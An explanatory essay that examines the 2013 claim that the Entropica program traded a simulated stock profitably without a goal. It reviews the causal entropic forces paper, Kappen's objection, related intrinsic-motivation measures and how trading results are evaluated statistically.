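# Claims that an AI learned to trade stocks profitably without being given a goal, and how to test them

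## The 2013 claim and what it asserts

In 2013 the physicist and computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross presented Entropica, a computer program he offered as evidence that intelligent behaviour can arise from one physical principle. The program pushes whatever system it controls towards states with a high causal path entropy, a measure of how varied a system's possible futures are from its present state up to a fixed time. He played a video about Entropica in *An equation for intelligence*, a talk at the independent event TEDxBeaconStreet, which his own list of appearances dates to 17 November 2013. The narrator says that Entropica could pass several animal intelligence tests, play human games "and even earn money trading stocks; all without ...". The video is older than the talk, since the science writer Philip Ball was discussing it that May.

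The trading demonstration comes last in the video and lasts about twelve seconds. The narrator describes Entropica "spontaneously discovering" a "buy low, sell high strategy on a simulated range traded stock" and growing the money under its management exponentially. A range-traded stock is one whose price moves up and down inside a band, say between $90 and $110, so anyone who buys near the bottom and waits can sell near the top. "Simulated" means that a computer generated the price and no real money was involved. "Exponentially" means only that the account grew by about the same percentage in each equal period. An account gaining 1% a week grows exponentially, but so does a savings account paying 2% a year. The narrator doesn't mention the growth rate, trading costs or length of the run. He says the ability would have broad uses in finance and insurance.

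Some accounts soon dropped the word "simulated". io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, an interview with Wissner-Gross, repeated that Entropica could earn money trading stocks. SQ Online's *An Equation for Intelligence*, in a student magazine, described the program as "maximizing portfolios through stock exchanges", and *The Computational Theory of Intelligence* (2014), a research paper, credited the underlying idea with "maximizing profit potential in the stock market". Ball (2013) was more careful, asking in *Stuck in the middle again* whether Entropica had really made money or had just done passably in some simple simulation of a market. It was a simulation, according to the narrator's own description.

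Most of the attention went to the missing goal rather than the profit. People who build an AI system ordinarily choose a number for it to increase, such as points in a game or the balance of an account. Wissner-Gross said in Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) that his system "does not require the explicit specification of a goal, unlike essentially any other" AI, and that it "self-determines what its own objective is". He also called the work a grand unified theory of intelligence, and a company he had founded was exploring commercial uses in robotics, economics and defence. The BBC covered the research, and Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* (2013) summarised the BBC report. TED's editors later featured the talk on their site as *A new equation for intelligence* (2013).

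Some of the attention was hostile. In *A Grand Unified Theory of Everything*, a New Yorker article, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2013) wrote that language, stock trading and chess each rest on different principles, so a single method for all of them amounted to "a television set that walks your dog". They saw no results beyond a handful of toy problems. Ball at first thought them unfair, but then he watched the video. He found the scientific paper sober and interesting and thought the video claimed much more than the paper did, a distinction that still seems right.

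### What the published record contains

*Causal Entropic Forces*, by Wissner-Gross and Freer, appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in April 2013 and reports simulations of four mechanical systems. A particle moves to the middle of a box. A cart swings a hanging pole upright and keeps it there. A disc knocks a smaller disc into a narrow tube to free a third disc stuck inside. Two discs pull on both ends of a string together to bring an object within reach. None of the simulations involves trading. The closest the paper comes to finance is one sentence suggesting that causal entropy might supply a physical definition of wealth. Of the video's seven demonstrations, the pole, the tool and the cooperating discs have counterparts in the paper, but the game of Pong, the social network, the fleet of ships and the stock do not.

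Wissner-Gross and Freer never refer the reader to their supplement for anything about a market, though a trading experiment could conceivably be described there. They say the supplement contains movies and further details of the example systems, the calculations and the control experiments. They cite four movies, one for each mechanical system. In a conference abstract, *A Thermodynamic Model for Behavioral Intelligence*, they also mention only classical mechanical systems.

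The authors also promised to release their general-purpose simulation software. Hewitt (2013), in *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces*, told readers of the news site Phys.org that they could get a demonstration version from the authors' website. Outsiders have since written their own versions, though not for trading. The programmer dyth (2017), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, tried to rebuild the particle in a box but warns that the code "cannot reproduce the experiment reliably"; in the example shown, the program pushes the particle the wrong way. *Notes On Entropic Forcing* describes a repaired Python program for the same box. Fishberg, Wong and Huver, in *AutonomousAgents*, applied the idea to mazes and checkers.

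Wissner-Gross does not seem to have published a later account either. His curriculum vitae lists 24 publications, none with a title about the trading demonstration. On his website, the entry for the 2013 paper links to the supplement and a demonstration video, but not to any trading code or data. His list of patents includes a "Causal entropy engine", but only as a 2012 provisional application, a type of filing that the US patent office does not examine or ordinarily publish. The same lists include a 2010 paper with Freer on "relativistic statistical arbitrage", about trading between exchanges so far apart that the speed of light delays their prices, and a patent the two hold on a related trading system. That work is a separate project that predates the Entropica paper, so it does not document the trading demonstration.

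The public evidence for the trading demonstration is about twelve seconds of narrated video. This is no reason to think anyone faked it, and a program of this type could quite plausibly do what the narrator describes in a market built like that one. But nobody outside the project can check what price information the program had, what actions it could take, or how often it failed before the run shown.

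### Three assertions in one sentence

"It earned money trading stocks without being told to" combines at least three claims, and evidence for one can provide no support for the others.

One assertion is that the agent had no goal. To test it, someone has to read the program's specification and find out which quantity the program maximises and what counts as a different future when the system is a trading account. Profit figures, however large, can't settle the question. Wissner-Gross's wording shifts between a weaker and a stronger version of the claim. He told io9 that the results came "without assigning any explicit goals", which describes what the designers typed in. The video's narrator goes further, saying of the pole-balancing cart that "we never gave ENTROPICA a goal". In the talk itself, Wissner-Gross argues that goal-seeking emerges from the drive to keep options open, and he compares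 it to an investor who ties up cash now to be richer later. On that account the program does end up with goals, and what is new is where they come from. Marcus and Davis doubted even this, writing that whether the right behaviour emerges depends on how somebody sets up each simulation.

Another assertion is that the program discovered the strategy itself. A list of everything the designers supplied would settle this. Inside Science reported that the researchers "gave it models" of the situations it faced, while Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that agents could in practice sample possible futures from models they had learned. "Spontaneously discovering" could describe two different cases. If the program's model of the price already included the band from $90 to $110, the program worked out a plan from known rules, much as a chess program finds a checkmate, and discovered nothing about the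 market. If it had only a record of past prices and had to infer that there was a band, it did learn something about the market.

Another claim is that the strategy is profitable in real markets. The narrator never quite says this, and arguably withdraws it by saying "simulated", but most people would take "earn money trading stocks" to mean it, and the later retellings repeated it. Supporting this claim requires a trading record on real prices, after costs, over a period that the designers had not used to build the program. Whether the program had a goal is irrelevant to this claim.

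Some of these assertions can be true while others are false. For example, a program explicitly told to maximise profit might find a sound strategy that no human had thought of, while one without that instruction might make money in a simplified market but lose everything in a real one.

### How to measure a trading result

A program's stated objective is the quantity that its designers explicitly set it to maximise or minimise. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the objective is usually a total of rewards, which are numbers the program receives after its actions. For example, a trading program might receive +3 on a day when its account gains $3 and −2 on a day when the account loses $2, for a total of 1. Training adjusts the program so that such totals rise.

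A return is the percentage change in the value of an investment, so $100 that becomes $103 has returned 3%. Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, which measures how widely they scatter around their average. Suppose a strategy returns 3% in half of its months and loses 1% in the other half, in no particular order. Its average return is 1% a month and its volatility is 2% a month. Ignoring compounding, the average return over a year is 12%. Volatility grows with the square root of time, because good and bad months partly cancel, so over a year it is 2% × √12, or about 6.9%.

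The Sharpe ratio is the mean return above the risk-free rate (the return on a safe investment such as short-term government debt) divided by the standard deviation of returns, and people usually quote it per year. With a risk-free rate of 3%, the strategy just described has a Sharpe ratio of (12 − 3) / 6.9, or 1.3. Borrowing to double every bet would double both the extra return and the volatility, leaving the ratio unchanged. This makes it a better measure than raw profit, which anyone can inflate by betting more.

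A backtest is a simulation of how a trading strategy would have done on past prices. Take the rule "buy below $95, sell above $105" and the price record 100, 94, 99, 106. The backtest buys at 94, sells at 106 and shows a profit of $12 a share. If the person who wrote the rule picked $95 and $105 after looking at those four prices, the profit is very weak evidence that the rule works. The remedy is to test the rule on held-out data, which played no part in building or choosing the strategy. Suppose the next prices, which the rule's writer had not seen, are 94, 88 and 80. The rule buys at 94 and is down $14 a share when the price reaches 80, because the stock has left its earlier range.

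Even on held-out data, a Sharpe ratio is only a rough estimate. Over y years, its standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is about 1/√y when the true ratio is small. With n independent returns a year, there are ny returns in total, and the standard error of their average is the volatility per period divided by √(ny). The ratio for a single period divides that average by the same volatility, so its standard error is about 1/√(ny). Converting the ratio to a yearly figure multiplies both the ratio and its standard error by √n, which gives a standard error of about 1/√y. The true ratio needs to be small because the volatility is also an estimate, and its error adds almost nothing in that case.

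Because n cancels, recording returns daily instead of monthly hardly makes the estimate more precise; greater precision requires more years of data. After one year the standard error is 1, so a strategy with no merit has about a one in ten chance of showing a Sharpe ratio of 1.3 or better. After four years the standard error is 0.5, and that chance falls to about one in 200. A strategy whose true ratio is 0.5 needs 16 years for its expected result to be two standard errors above zero.

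Because the market was simulated, Wissner-Gross could have run Entropica on his range-traded stock for a thousand years. That would have brought the standard error down to about 0.03 and shown almost beyond doubt whether the program makes money on that stock, but it would not have helped show whether it makes money on real stocks.

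## How an agent that keeps its options open works

Entropy in physics measures how many microscopic arrangements fit what an observer can see. A gas has far more arrangements when it fills a whole box than when it is confined to the left half, so it spreads as soon as someone removes the partition. The same tendency can produce a pull, which physicists call an entropic force. For example, the long molecules in a rubber band have many crumpled arrangements and few straight ones, so the ends of a stretched band are drawn together. Wissner-Gross and Freer kept the pull towards higher entropy but counted the courses a system could take from now until a fixed time in the future, instead of its current arrangements.

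### Path entropy and the force

They define the causal path entropy of a state as

S(X, τ) = −k ∫ Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t)

Here X is the system's present state, meaning the positions and momenta of all its parts, and τ (tau) is how far ahead the calculation looks. x(0) is the same present state written as the start of a path, and x(t) is one whole path, a record of the system's state at every moment up to τ. Pr(x(t)|x(0)) is the probability that the system follows that path from x(0), allowing for everything its surroundings might do. ln is the natural logarithm, and the integral sign with Dx(t) means adding up the result over all possible paths. Boltzmann's constant, k, only converts the total into physical units, so it can be set to 1 here.

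For example, suppose a token in a corridor of five squares moves one square left or right on each coin toss. Over two moves, it has four possible paths from the middle square, three from a square next to the middle, and two from an end square, because the end walls block the others. If the possible paths are equally likely, the formula reduces to the logarithm of their number. The path entropy is then 1.39 in the middle, 1.10 one square away and 0.69 at the ends.

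The force is F = T∇S. The gradient, ∇S, gives the direction in which a small change to the present state raises the path entropy fastest, and how steeply it rises. In the corridor, it points to the middle and is steepest at the ends. Wissner-Gross and Freer call T the causal path temperature, and it sets the strength of the force. T and the horizon, τ, are the force's only free parameters. The force vanishes if the horizon is zero. It also vanishes if the dynamics are the same everywhere, because no place then has a higher path entropy than another, so they confine their systems to a bounded region. Finally, it vanishes if neither the system nor its surroundings have any randomness, because there is then only one future.

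### The procedure and its model of the world

To make this definition something a computer can estimate, Wissner-Gross and Freer assume that a heat bath gives the driven parts of the system random kicks at short, regular intervals, and that the system follows ordinary mechanics between kicks. The force is then an average of the possible first kicks, giving more weight to kicks that lead to a greater diversity of long-term paths.

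A program can estimate that average by sampling. It copies the current state into a simulator, applies a random first kick and keeps applying random kicks until the horizon. It does this many times (200 in the default settings of dyth's attempted reconstruction) and measures how varied the futures are. Then it pushes the real system in the direction of the first kicks that led to more varied futures, moves forward one short step and starts again.

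The method needs a simulator, which the designers seem to have supplied in the 2013 experiments. The derivation starts from the system's equations of motion, including its internal forces, and calculates the path probabilities from them. The article doesn't describe a program learning those equations, and it mentions learned models only as a possibility. dyth's reconstruction drew on pseudocode and equations in the article's supplement, according to an earlier description of the program on a Dependabot page. The program's agent explores by running random walks through the environment, a file of rules that the programmer writes. If the trading demonstration worked the same way, its program had the rule that generated the price.

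The designer also has to supply the possible actions. *Resilience as pathway diversity* (2019) uses causal entropy only to describe how many pathways are open to someone, and notes that a modeller must first make the agents' possible actions explicit.

### The four mechanical experiments

In the simplest of the four experiments, the force pushes a particle to the centre of a two-dimensional box, the point farthest from the walls, where random motion can take it along the greatest variety of paths. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that without the force, the particle's average position would still drift to the centre, but its most likely position would stay where it started. The average would drift because random motion eventually spreads the particle's possible positions evenly over the box.

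In the cart-and-pole experiment, the force acts only on the cart. Once upright, the pole wobbles slightly, which the authors compare to the sway of a standing person. They say the pole swings up because it can easily reach any other angle from upright. A pole whirling in circles would also pass through every angle, but always in the same direction, which would limit the range of its momenta.

In the tool-use puzzle, the force acts on disc I, which represents the animal and is too large to enter the tube where disc III is stuck. Once disc I has used the smaller disc II to knock disc III free, it can push disc III around directly. The formula measures the diversity of possible futures across the whole system, including the discs the force doesn't act on. Releasing disc III therefore raises the measured diversity a lot, since the disc adds almost nothing to it while stuck. If the designers had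 left disc III out of the system, releasing it would not have raised the measured diversity.

The cooperation puzzle puts two discs, each driven by its own force, in separate compartments. Each compartment has a handle attached to a shared string. Pulling both handles together lowers a bar and brings the target object on it within reach. The masses and drag were chosen to make a joint pull much stronger than a single or badly timed one, and the discs were placed unevenly so that they had to coordinate at the start. The discs lined up, pushed down together and then knocked the object about.

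The interesting behaviour appeared in all four systems when the force was strong enough and the horizon was long enough. For the force, kT had to be larger than the energy typical of the system's own motion, such as the energy needed to lift the hanging pole. The horizon had to be longer than the system's typical time scale, such as the time the pole takes to swing through a half-circle. If the horizon is shorter than one swing, the program's calculation leaves out what the swing leads to. The article reports no success rates, so it is hard to judge how reliably the behaviour appeared.

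### Kappen's objection

Hilbert Kappen, a neurophysics researcher at Radboud University in Nijmegen, argued in *Comment* (2013) that the formula can't produce these results. He considered systems that move in small time steps. The next state depends only on the present one, which makes the system a first-order Markov process, and each step adds a random kick drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. For any such system, the path entropy is the sum of the entropies of the steps, and each step's entropy depends only on the size of the kicks. For one coordinate with kick variance ν, a step's entropy is ½ ln(2πν) + ½.

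Gravity, springs and motors move the centre of the bell curve for the next state, but they do not change its width. If the kicks are equally large everywhere, every step therefore adds the same amount to the path entropy. With ν = 1, each step adds 1.42, so ten steps give a path entropy of 14.2 whether the pole is hanging down or standing upright. Because the path entropy is the same in every state, it has no gradient, and the force is zero.

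Each path can also be described as a list of kicks. From a given start, each list produces one path, and anyone who knew the dynamics could work out the kicks from the path. There are therefore as many paths as lists, and the lists are the same from every start. So an upright pole has the same number of possible futures as a hanging one, even though its futures are more dramatic.

The 2013 article appears to meet Kappen's conditions. Wissner-Gross and Freer write the path probability as a first-order Markov chain, and their random force has the same strength everywhere. Their final formula also gives zero as long as no path meets a boundary, because a kick to the left and an equally hard kick to the right are equally likely and cancel in the average.

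Kappen also considers shrinking the time steps until time is continuous, at which point the path entropy diverges and is no longer well defined. The natural replacement is relative entropy, which compares the system's paths with those of a reference system that has the same noise but different dynamics. Relative entropy does depend on the starting state and might supply a force, but the article never specifies a reference system.

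The original formula could still work if walls absorb the paths that hit them, because probability then disappears near the walls and the path entropy depends on where the system starts. The corridor example above worked in a similar way, by deleting the paths that ran through the ends. Kappen accepts this, but says that the behaviour would then come entirely from the system's interaction with the walls. He adds that the collisions in all the examples are explicitly elastic, so objects bounce off without losing energy. A bouncing path is a mirror image of the path that would have carried on, so no probability disappears. In the corridor, a token that bounces has four futures from every square, provided the record shows which way it was moving, and the force is zero again.

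This is hard to reconcile with the article's derivation, which gives probability zero to any path that leaves the allowed region. That sounds more like deleting paths than bouncing them. If the simulations deleted paths, the boundaries produced a real force. If everything bounced, no path ever left the region, so the assumption had no effect. Boundaries could easily explain why a particle moves to the middle of its box, but it is much harder to see how they would lift a pole, which can turn through a full circle without touching a boundary.

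Kappen allows for one more exception. If some parts of the system are hidden from the calculation, the visible parts no longer form a first-order Markov process, and the path entropy may vary. He thinks this might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, though not the particle or the pole. But the article measures diversity over every part of the system and never mentions a need to hide any, so the exception probably doesn't help.

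Wissner-Gross and Freer don't seem to have published a reply. In the other formal comment, *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, Canessa (2013) argues that their main relations had already appeared in a model he published in 2004, in which moving particles that do not interact form an elastic body. He sets four of their equations beside four from that model, and the two sets do look alike. However, his sums run over the states of a system rather than its future paths and contain no time horizon, so the comment has little bearing on whether looking ahead produces intelligent behaviour.

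### What working programs measure

The simulations could be genuine even if Kappen's argument is right, probably because working programs measure something close to path entropy that does vary from state to state. Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2017) describe such a program in detail in *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour*. They start from the same formula and generate random trajectories for each agent from equations of motion that they supply. They weight each trajectory by the average squared distance of its points from the centre of those points, which they treat as an approximation to the path's share of the possible futures. A trajectory that bumps into a neighbour covers less ground and gets less weight, so agents move away from crowded places. As the trajectories grew longer, 800 simulated agents formed short chains, then a labyrinth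 and finally a network of cells.

The spread of paths and their entropy are different quantities. Two starting points can have the same number of paths but differ greatly in how far those paths range, and a measure of spread will give them different values. The attempts to rebuild the particle in a box similarly replaced path entropy with another measure. dyth's program estimates how densely the end points of its random walks cluster. The program in *Notes On Entropic Forcing* also estimates the density of future states and pushes its particle away from the moves whose outcomes are most alike, and the particle ends up at the centre. Finding out whether Wissner-Gross and Freer did something similar would require their original code.

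*Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (Turner, 2023) avoids the problem by having agents seek varied views. The agents are discs on a plane, and at each step they can keep their speed, speed up, slow down, or turn 15 degrees left or right. Each agent works through the tree of its own possible moves, usually six steps deep, assuming that all the others will keep moving in a straight line. At every point in the tree, it computes what a ring of sensors would register, with each sensor reading either "disc" or "no disc". It then makes the immediate move whose branch contains the most varied views, measured by entropy. Kappen's result does not apply, since views depend on where the other agents are. An agent far from the group sees almost nothing whatever it does, and one deep in a dense crowd sees discs in every direction.

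Turner's agents form flocks and move in nearly the same direction, although they follow no rule for staying together or lining up. With other speeds and turning angles, they form looser, rotating groups. Flocks form only if the agents look at least about three steps ahead and have somewhere between 10 and 100 sensors. This is probably the clearest demonstration that keeping options open can produce organised behaviour, since anyone can count the quantity that the agents maximise. It also shows that the behaviour depends heavily on what is counted.

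### Empowerment

Eight years before the Entropica paper, the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about the state that follows them:

C(x₀) = max I(final state; actions | x₀)

Here x₀ is the present state, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the final state. The maximum is over all the probabilities the agent could assign to its actions. If a room has four buttons and each opens a different door, the empowerment is two bits, enough to pick one of four. If each button opens a door at random, the empowerment is zero, although the future is just as varied. Path entropy is the same for both rooms because it includes variety that the agent doesn't control.

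*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) connects the two ideas by defining a family of measures that includes ordinary empowerment and a "kicked" variant of causal entropic forcing. In the kicked variant, the agent chooses only its first action, and uncontrolled variation doesn't count. The paper shows that, for weak actions, measures in this family depend on how sensitive the system is to being pushed. That sensitivity changes from state to state, and is high for a pole balanced upright, where a touch decides which way the pole falls.

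They tested the measures on a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The program looked only half a second ahead and at each moment took the action that most increased its score. It swung the pendulum back and forth until it reached the top, after about 13 seconds with ordinary empowerment and about 10 with the kicked variant, and then held it there with very small corrections. Maximizing empowerment also raised a double pendulum with a motor only at its middle joint, and a pole on a cart. Empowerment is therefore a sound way to get the result that, by Kappen's argument, path entropy can't produce. But the method needs a model, and this controller starts with the equations of motion. Tiomkin and colleagues think a program could estimate the local dynamics from data instead.

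### Maximum occupancy and constrained entropy

The maximum occupancy principle returns to counting varied futures, this time with the agent's own choices as the main source of variety. In Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, an agent maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ, aₜ)]

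H(A|sₜ) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in its state at time t, so it is high when the agent might do many different things. H(S′|sₜ, aₜ) is the entropy of the next state after the agent acts, which measures how unpredictable the result of an action is. α and β weight the two entropies, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes the distant future count for less. Most of the experiments set β to zero, so only the variety of the agent's actions counts.

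In a space without obstacles or dangers, the best policy under this objective is to wander at random. This fits with Kappen's zero force, because the agent has no reason to go anywhere in particular when every place offers the same choices. Its behavior becomes structured once the designers add states such as starvation, in which it can do only one thing forever. The agent gains no more entropy after entering such a state, so it has to avoid it to keep its total entropy high.

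Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put an agent in a building of four rooms with food in the corners and an energy store that ran down with every step. The agent roamed through all four rooms when its store was full and went straight to food when it was low. An agent rewarded for eating stayed near one food source most of the time, and an agent that moved at random starved before it got far. In a game of cat and mouse, the mouse lured the cat around an obstacle to get it away from the food, going clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A mouse rewarded for staying alive also did this, but went clockwise in up to 90% of cases.

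On the cart and pole, the occupancy agent constantly swung the pole from side to side within the permitted 36 degrees of vertical, whereas an agent rewarded for survival kept it nearly upright. A simulated four-legged robot that received no reward learned by trial and error to stand, walk and sometimes jump, because falling over ended the run. The 2013 article doesn't report such learning for any of its systems.

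In these experiments the agent could see everything relevant. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, tested an occupancy agent that could not. It lives on a grid of 25 squares with two food sources, and it can find out whether a source holds food only by going there. They compared it with an agent built on active inference, a theory in which agents act to reach preferred states and to reduce their uncertainty. When they tuned the randomness so that the two agents chose about equally unpredictably and lived about equally long, the occupancy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times. An empowerment agent looking five steps ahead stayed around one source because the other was beyond its horizon, and a longer horizon would have required too much computation.

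Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that all three theories maximise entropy under a constraint. Empowerment requires that the agent control the variety, and active inference requires outcomes that fit the agent's model of what it should experience. The constraint in maximum occupancy is less obvious, but Kiefer finds it in the way the theory's experiments represent death. A dead agent has only one available action and therefore no entropy, so an agent that maximises entropy will avoid dying. In a more realistic physical model, death would break down the boundary between the agent and its surroundings and raise the entropy of the whole, so an agent that simply maximised entropy ought to favour death. Kiefer attributes the agent's survival to the designers' decision to divide the world in advance into an agent with actions and an environment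 without them.

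## Whether an agent with no stated profit objective has a goal

Suppose a share costs $10. A trader with $1,000 can hold any whole number of shares from 0 to 100, which makes 101 possible holdings, and a trader with $2,000 has 201. A program that tries to have as many possible holdings as it can will therefore try to get more money, even if its designers never mentioned profit. Wissner-Gross makes a similar argument in his Edge essay *Engines Of Freedom*, where he calls wealth "arguably just a measure of freedom" and describes financial markets as "the ultimate honeypot" for machines that seek freedom.

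The count changes if the designer describes the holdings differently. If the program records the percentage of the account in the stock, to the nearest whole percent, both traders have 101 possible holdings, from 0% to 100%. The extra $1,000 adds no possible holdings, although the market and the available trades have not changed.

### The path entropy of a trading account

Path entropy depends on the designer's description in the same way. The calculation below is original and does not come from Wissner-Gross and Freer.

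Let an account hold W dollars, and let the agent keep a fixed fraction f of it in one stock. In each step the stock's return, r, comes from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the account becomes

W′ = W(1 + fr)

With $1,000, half of it in the stock and a return of 2%, the account grows to $1,010. For a given W, the possible values of W′ also form a bell curve, with a standard deviation of W|f|σ. By the formula in Kappen's argument, one step therefore has an entropy of

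ln W + ln(|f|σ) + 1.42

The first term arises because the same percentage return changes a larger account by more dollars. A 2% return adds $10 to the $1,000 account and $20 to a $2,000 account, so the larger account's possible future values span a range twice as wide in dollars.

The path entropy, S, is the sum over all the steps. The account may have grown or shrunk before a later step, so the sum uses the average value of ln W at each one. That average starts at ln W₀, where W₀ is the initial wealth, and changes by g per step, where g is the average of ln(1 + fr), the account's logarithmic growth. Over T steps the total is

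S = T ln W₀ + ½T(T − 1)g + T[ln(|f|σ) + 1.42]

Doubling the initial wealth adds T ln 2 to S, or about 69 over 100 steps. The slope of S with respect to W₀ is T/W₀, which is always positive, so the force always points towards more money. An extra dollar counts for ten times as much in an account of $1,000 as in one of $10,000. The middle term also favours growth, and its weight rises roughly with the square of the horizon. An agent that can change f at each step could raise its growth on a range-traded stock by buying near the bottom of the band and selling near the top. It could therefore plausibly arrive at the strategy in the video without being told to make a profit.

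Now let the designer record the logarithm of wealth instead of the dollars. When returns are small, ln(1 + fr) is close to fr, so each step simply adds fr to the logarithm. The next value then has a standard deviation of |f|σ, whatever the account holds, and the path entropy is

S = T[ln(|f|σ) + 1.42]

The formula no longer contains initial wealth, so an account of $1,000 and an account of $1 million have the same path entropy, and the agent has no tendency towards profit. This would be true without the approximation too, because the random amount that each step adds to the logarithm doesn't depend on the size of the account. Kappen's objection that equal kicks everywhere produce no force applies again, because taking logarithms makes the kicks equal.

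The dollar and logarithmic records contain the same information, since each can be calculated from the other. Both are in common use. Brokers report balances in dollars, and people who study stock returns routinely use logarithms. Yet only the dollar record gives the agent a reason to accumulate money, so in this model the goal comes from the designer's choice of variables. The result doesn't depend on using entropy in the strict sense. Some working programs instead measure how far the possible futures spread out, and when wealth doubles, that spread doubles in dollars but stays the same in logarithms.

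A bankruptcy rule would bring back part of the pull. If the simulation closed any account that fell to $100, leaving the agent unable to act, even an agent that records logarithms would avoid that balance, much as the occupancy agent avoided starvation. But it would hardly distinguish $100,000 from $1 million if its horizon were too short for either account to fall to $100, so it would not try to get rich.

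### Path entropy and the Kelly criterion

The growth term, g, also appears in the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets that the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly published in 1956. A Kelly investor holds a fraction f of their wealth in the stock, chosen to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which means maximising g. For small returns and a risk-free rate of zero, g is about fμ − ½f²σ², so the best fraction is μ/σ², which is zero if the stock has no expected return.

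Path entropy in dollars contains g, so an agent that maximises it may look like a Kelly investor. But the formula also contains T ln|f|, which rises with the size of the bet even if the bet is bad. For example, suppose a stock has an expected return of zero and a volatility of 1% a day, and an agent looking 201 days ahead chooses one fixed f. Per step, the part of S that depends on f is ln f − 0.005f², which is largest at f = 10. The agent would put ten times its wealth into the stock, borrowing nine-tenths of the money. Its growth would be −0.005 a day, so even with free borrowing a typical account would lose about 63% over the period.

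The agent accepts this loss because large bets make its futures more varied. An agent that recorded logarithms would bet as much as the rules allowed. Path entropy can therefore favour both wealth and gambles that destroy it. In the video that Wissner-Gross showed in his talk, the narrator calls the program's trading a "risk management ability", but path entropy rises with risk. The conflict may never have come up on a range-traded stock, since the price always returns to the band.

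The narration doesn't identify the variables that described the stock and the account. Ball complained in 2013 that the video gave no indication of how Entropica works. If the program counted dollars or shares, the designers had built in a preference for money, probably unintentionally. If it used logarithms of those amounts, something else must explain the profit.

### Whether maximising options counts as having a goal

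Wissner-Gross thinks his program develops goals because they help it keep its options open. Someone may squeeze through a tunnel because many places lie beyond it, or try to win a chess game for what the win will bring outside the game. Profit would be the same kind of goal, pursued because money leads to more options. The dollar calculation partly supports this view, because it contains no preference for money as such, and the tendency to seek money follows from the formula and the way accounts grow.

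His example of an investor who ties up cash to become richer later works only if the agent's horizon is long enough. An agent that looks one year ahead would refuse a bond that pays 50% after two years and can't be sold before then, because within that year buying it only removes options. An agent that looks three years ahead may well buy it. The designer therefore determines whether the agent invests or hoards cash by choosing the horizon.

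In his interview with io9, Wissner-Gross also pointed to computer programs that play Go, in which the best move preserves "the greatest fraction of possible wins". These programs sample possible futures and count the ones in which they win. The rules of Go define a win, and a programmer wrote them into the software. A program that kept the largest number of legal continuations open, whether they ended in wins or losses, would probably play much worse. The success of Go programs is therefore better evidence for looking ahead with a goal than without one.

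Readers of the forum LessWrong raised similar objections in a discussion thread, *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces*. One commenter called the principle a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, with entropy as the score. Another argued that any program designed to maximise some quantity in a simulation can solve some problems, and that much of the intelligence lies in "selecting in advance which quantity to maximise". A third compared it to a program that plays Nintendo games, some of them very well, by choosing whatever action most increases some value in the console's memory over a short time. The comparison suits the trading case because the dollar balance is also a value that happens to rise when trading goes well.

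The second commenter also objected that the researchers could run the tool-use simulation, see where the discs ended up and only then label them the hand, the tool and the food. This objection seems less damaging, because someone had to build the tube and trap a disc inside it before the run, and the puzzle resembles a task that psychologists give to animals. The objection is even weaker for trading, because an account balance means the same thing before and after the run.

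The objection about the set-up, which Marcus and Davis pressed in The New Yorker, is harder to answer. Davis later told Ball that physicists may like a short equation that produces something resembling intelligence, whereas he and Marcus care very little about parsimony and look for explanatory or computational power. The difference matters here because the equation alone does not fully explain the trading profit, which also depends on the variables, the horizon, the model of the price and the list of permitted trades. The designers supplied all of these, and changing just one can remove the tendency towards profit.

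Every program acts as if it were maximising something, so this can't show that any of them has a goal. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explains why in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. For any agent, we can define a utility function that gives 1 point whenever the agent does what it in fact does in that situation, and 0 points otherwise. The agent maximises this function perfectly, even if it is a robot that only twitches or a program that sells one share every Tuesday regardless of the price.

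Shah's argument doesn't show that Entropica had no goal, because the critics got its objective from the equation Wissner-Gross had published, not from its behaviour. When an agent explicitly represents the function it maximises, Shah expects goal-driven behaviour most of the time, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple. The occupancy agent from the previous section is an exception. It has an explicit objective, but in an empty space its best policy is to wander at random.

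If a goal is a stated objective, the narrator's sentence "we never gave ENTROPICA a goal" is false, because the designers told the program to maximise path entropy. They may well never have told it to make money. Whether money still worked as a goal depends on details that Wissner-Gross hasn't published. The most direct test would be to rerun the demonstration with the same market but different variables.

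### Where profit enters other kinds of training

Many trading programs have a stated objective other than profit. The most common is probably price prediction, in which training reduces the gap between the forecast and the actual price. Someone then has to add a rule for trading on the forecasts, such as "buy if the forecast is above today's price, otherwise sell", and that person has profit in mind. The more accurate forecast can even lead to the less profitable trade. Suppose a stock costs $100 today and $101 tomorrow. Training for accuracy favours a forecast of $99.90, which is off by $1.10, over a forecast of $104, which is off by $3. But under this rule, the $99.90 forecast leads to selling, which loses money, while the $104 forecast leads to buying, which makes money.

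In imitation learning, a program's objective is to match recorded decisions. If the designers use records from traders they picked for high returns, they have selected for profit through their choice of examples. The same program would learn to lose money if it were trained on the records of traders who lost money, and it would score just as well on its stated objective.

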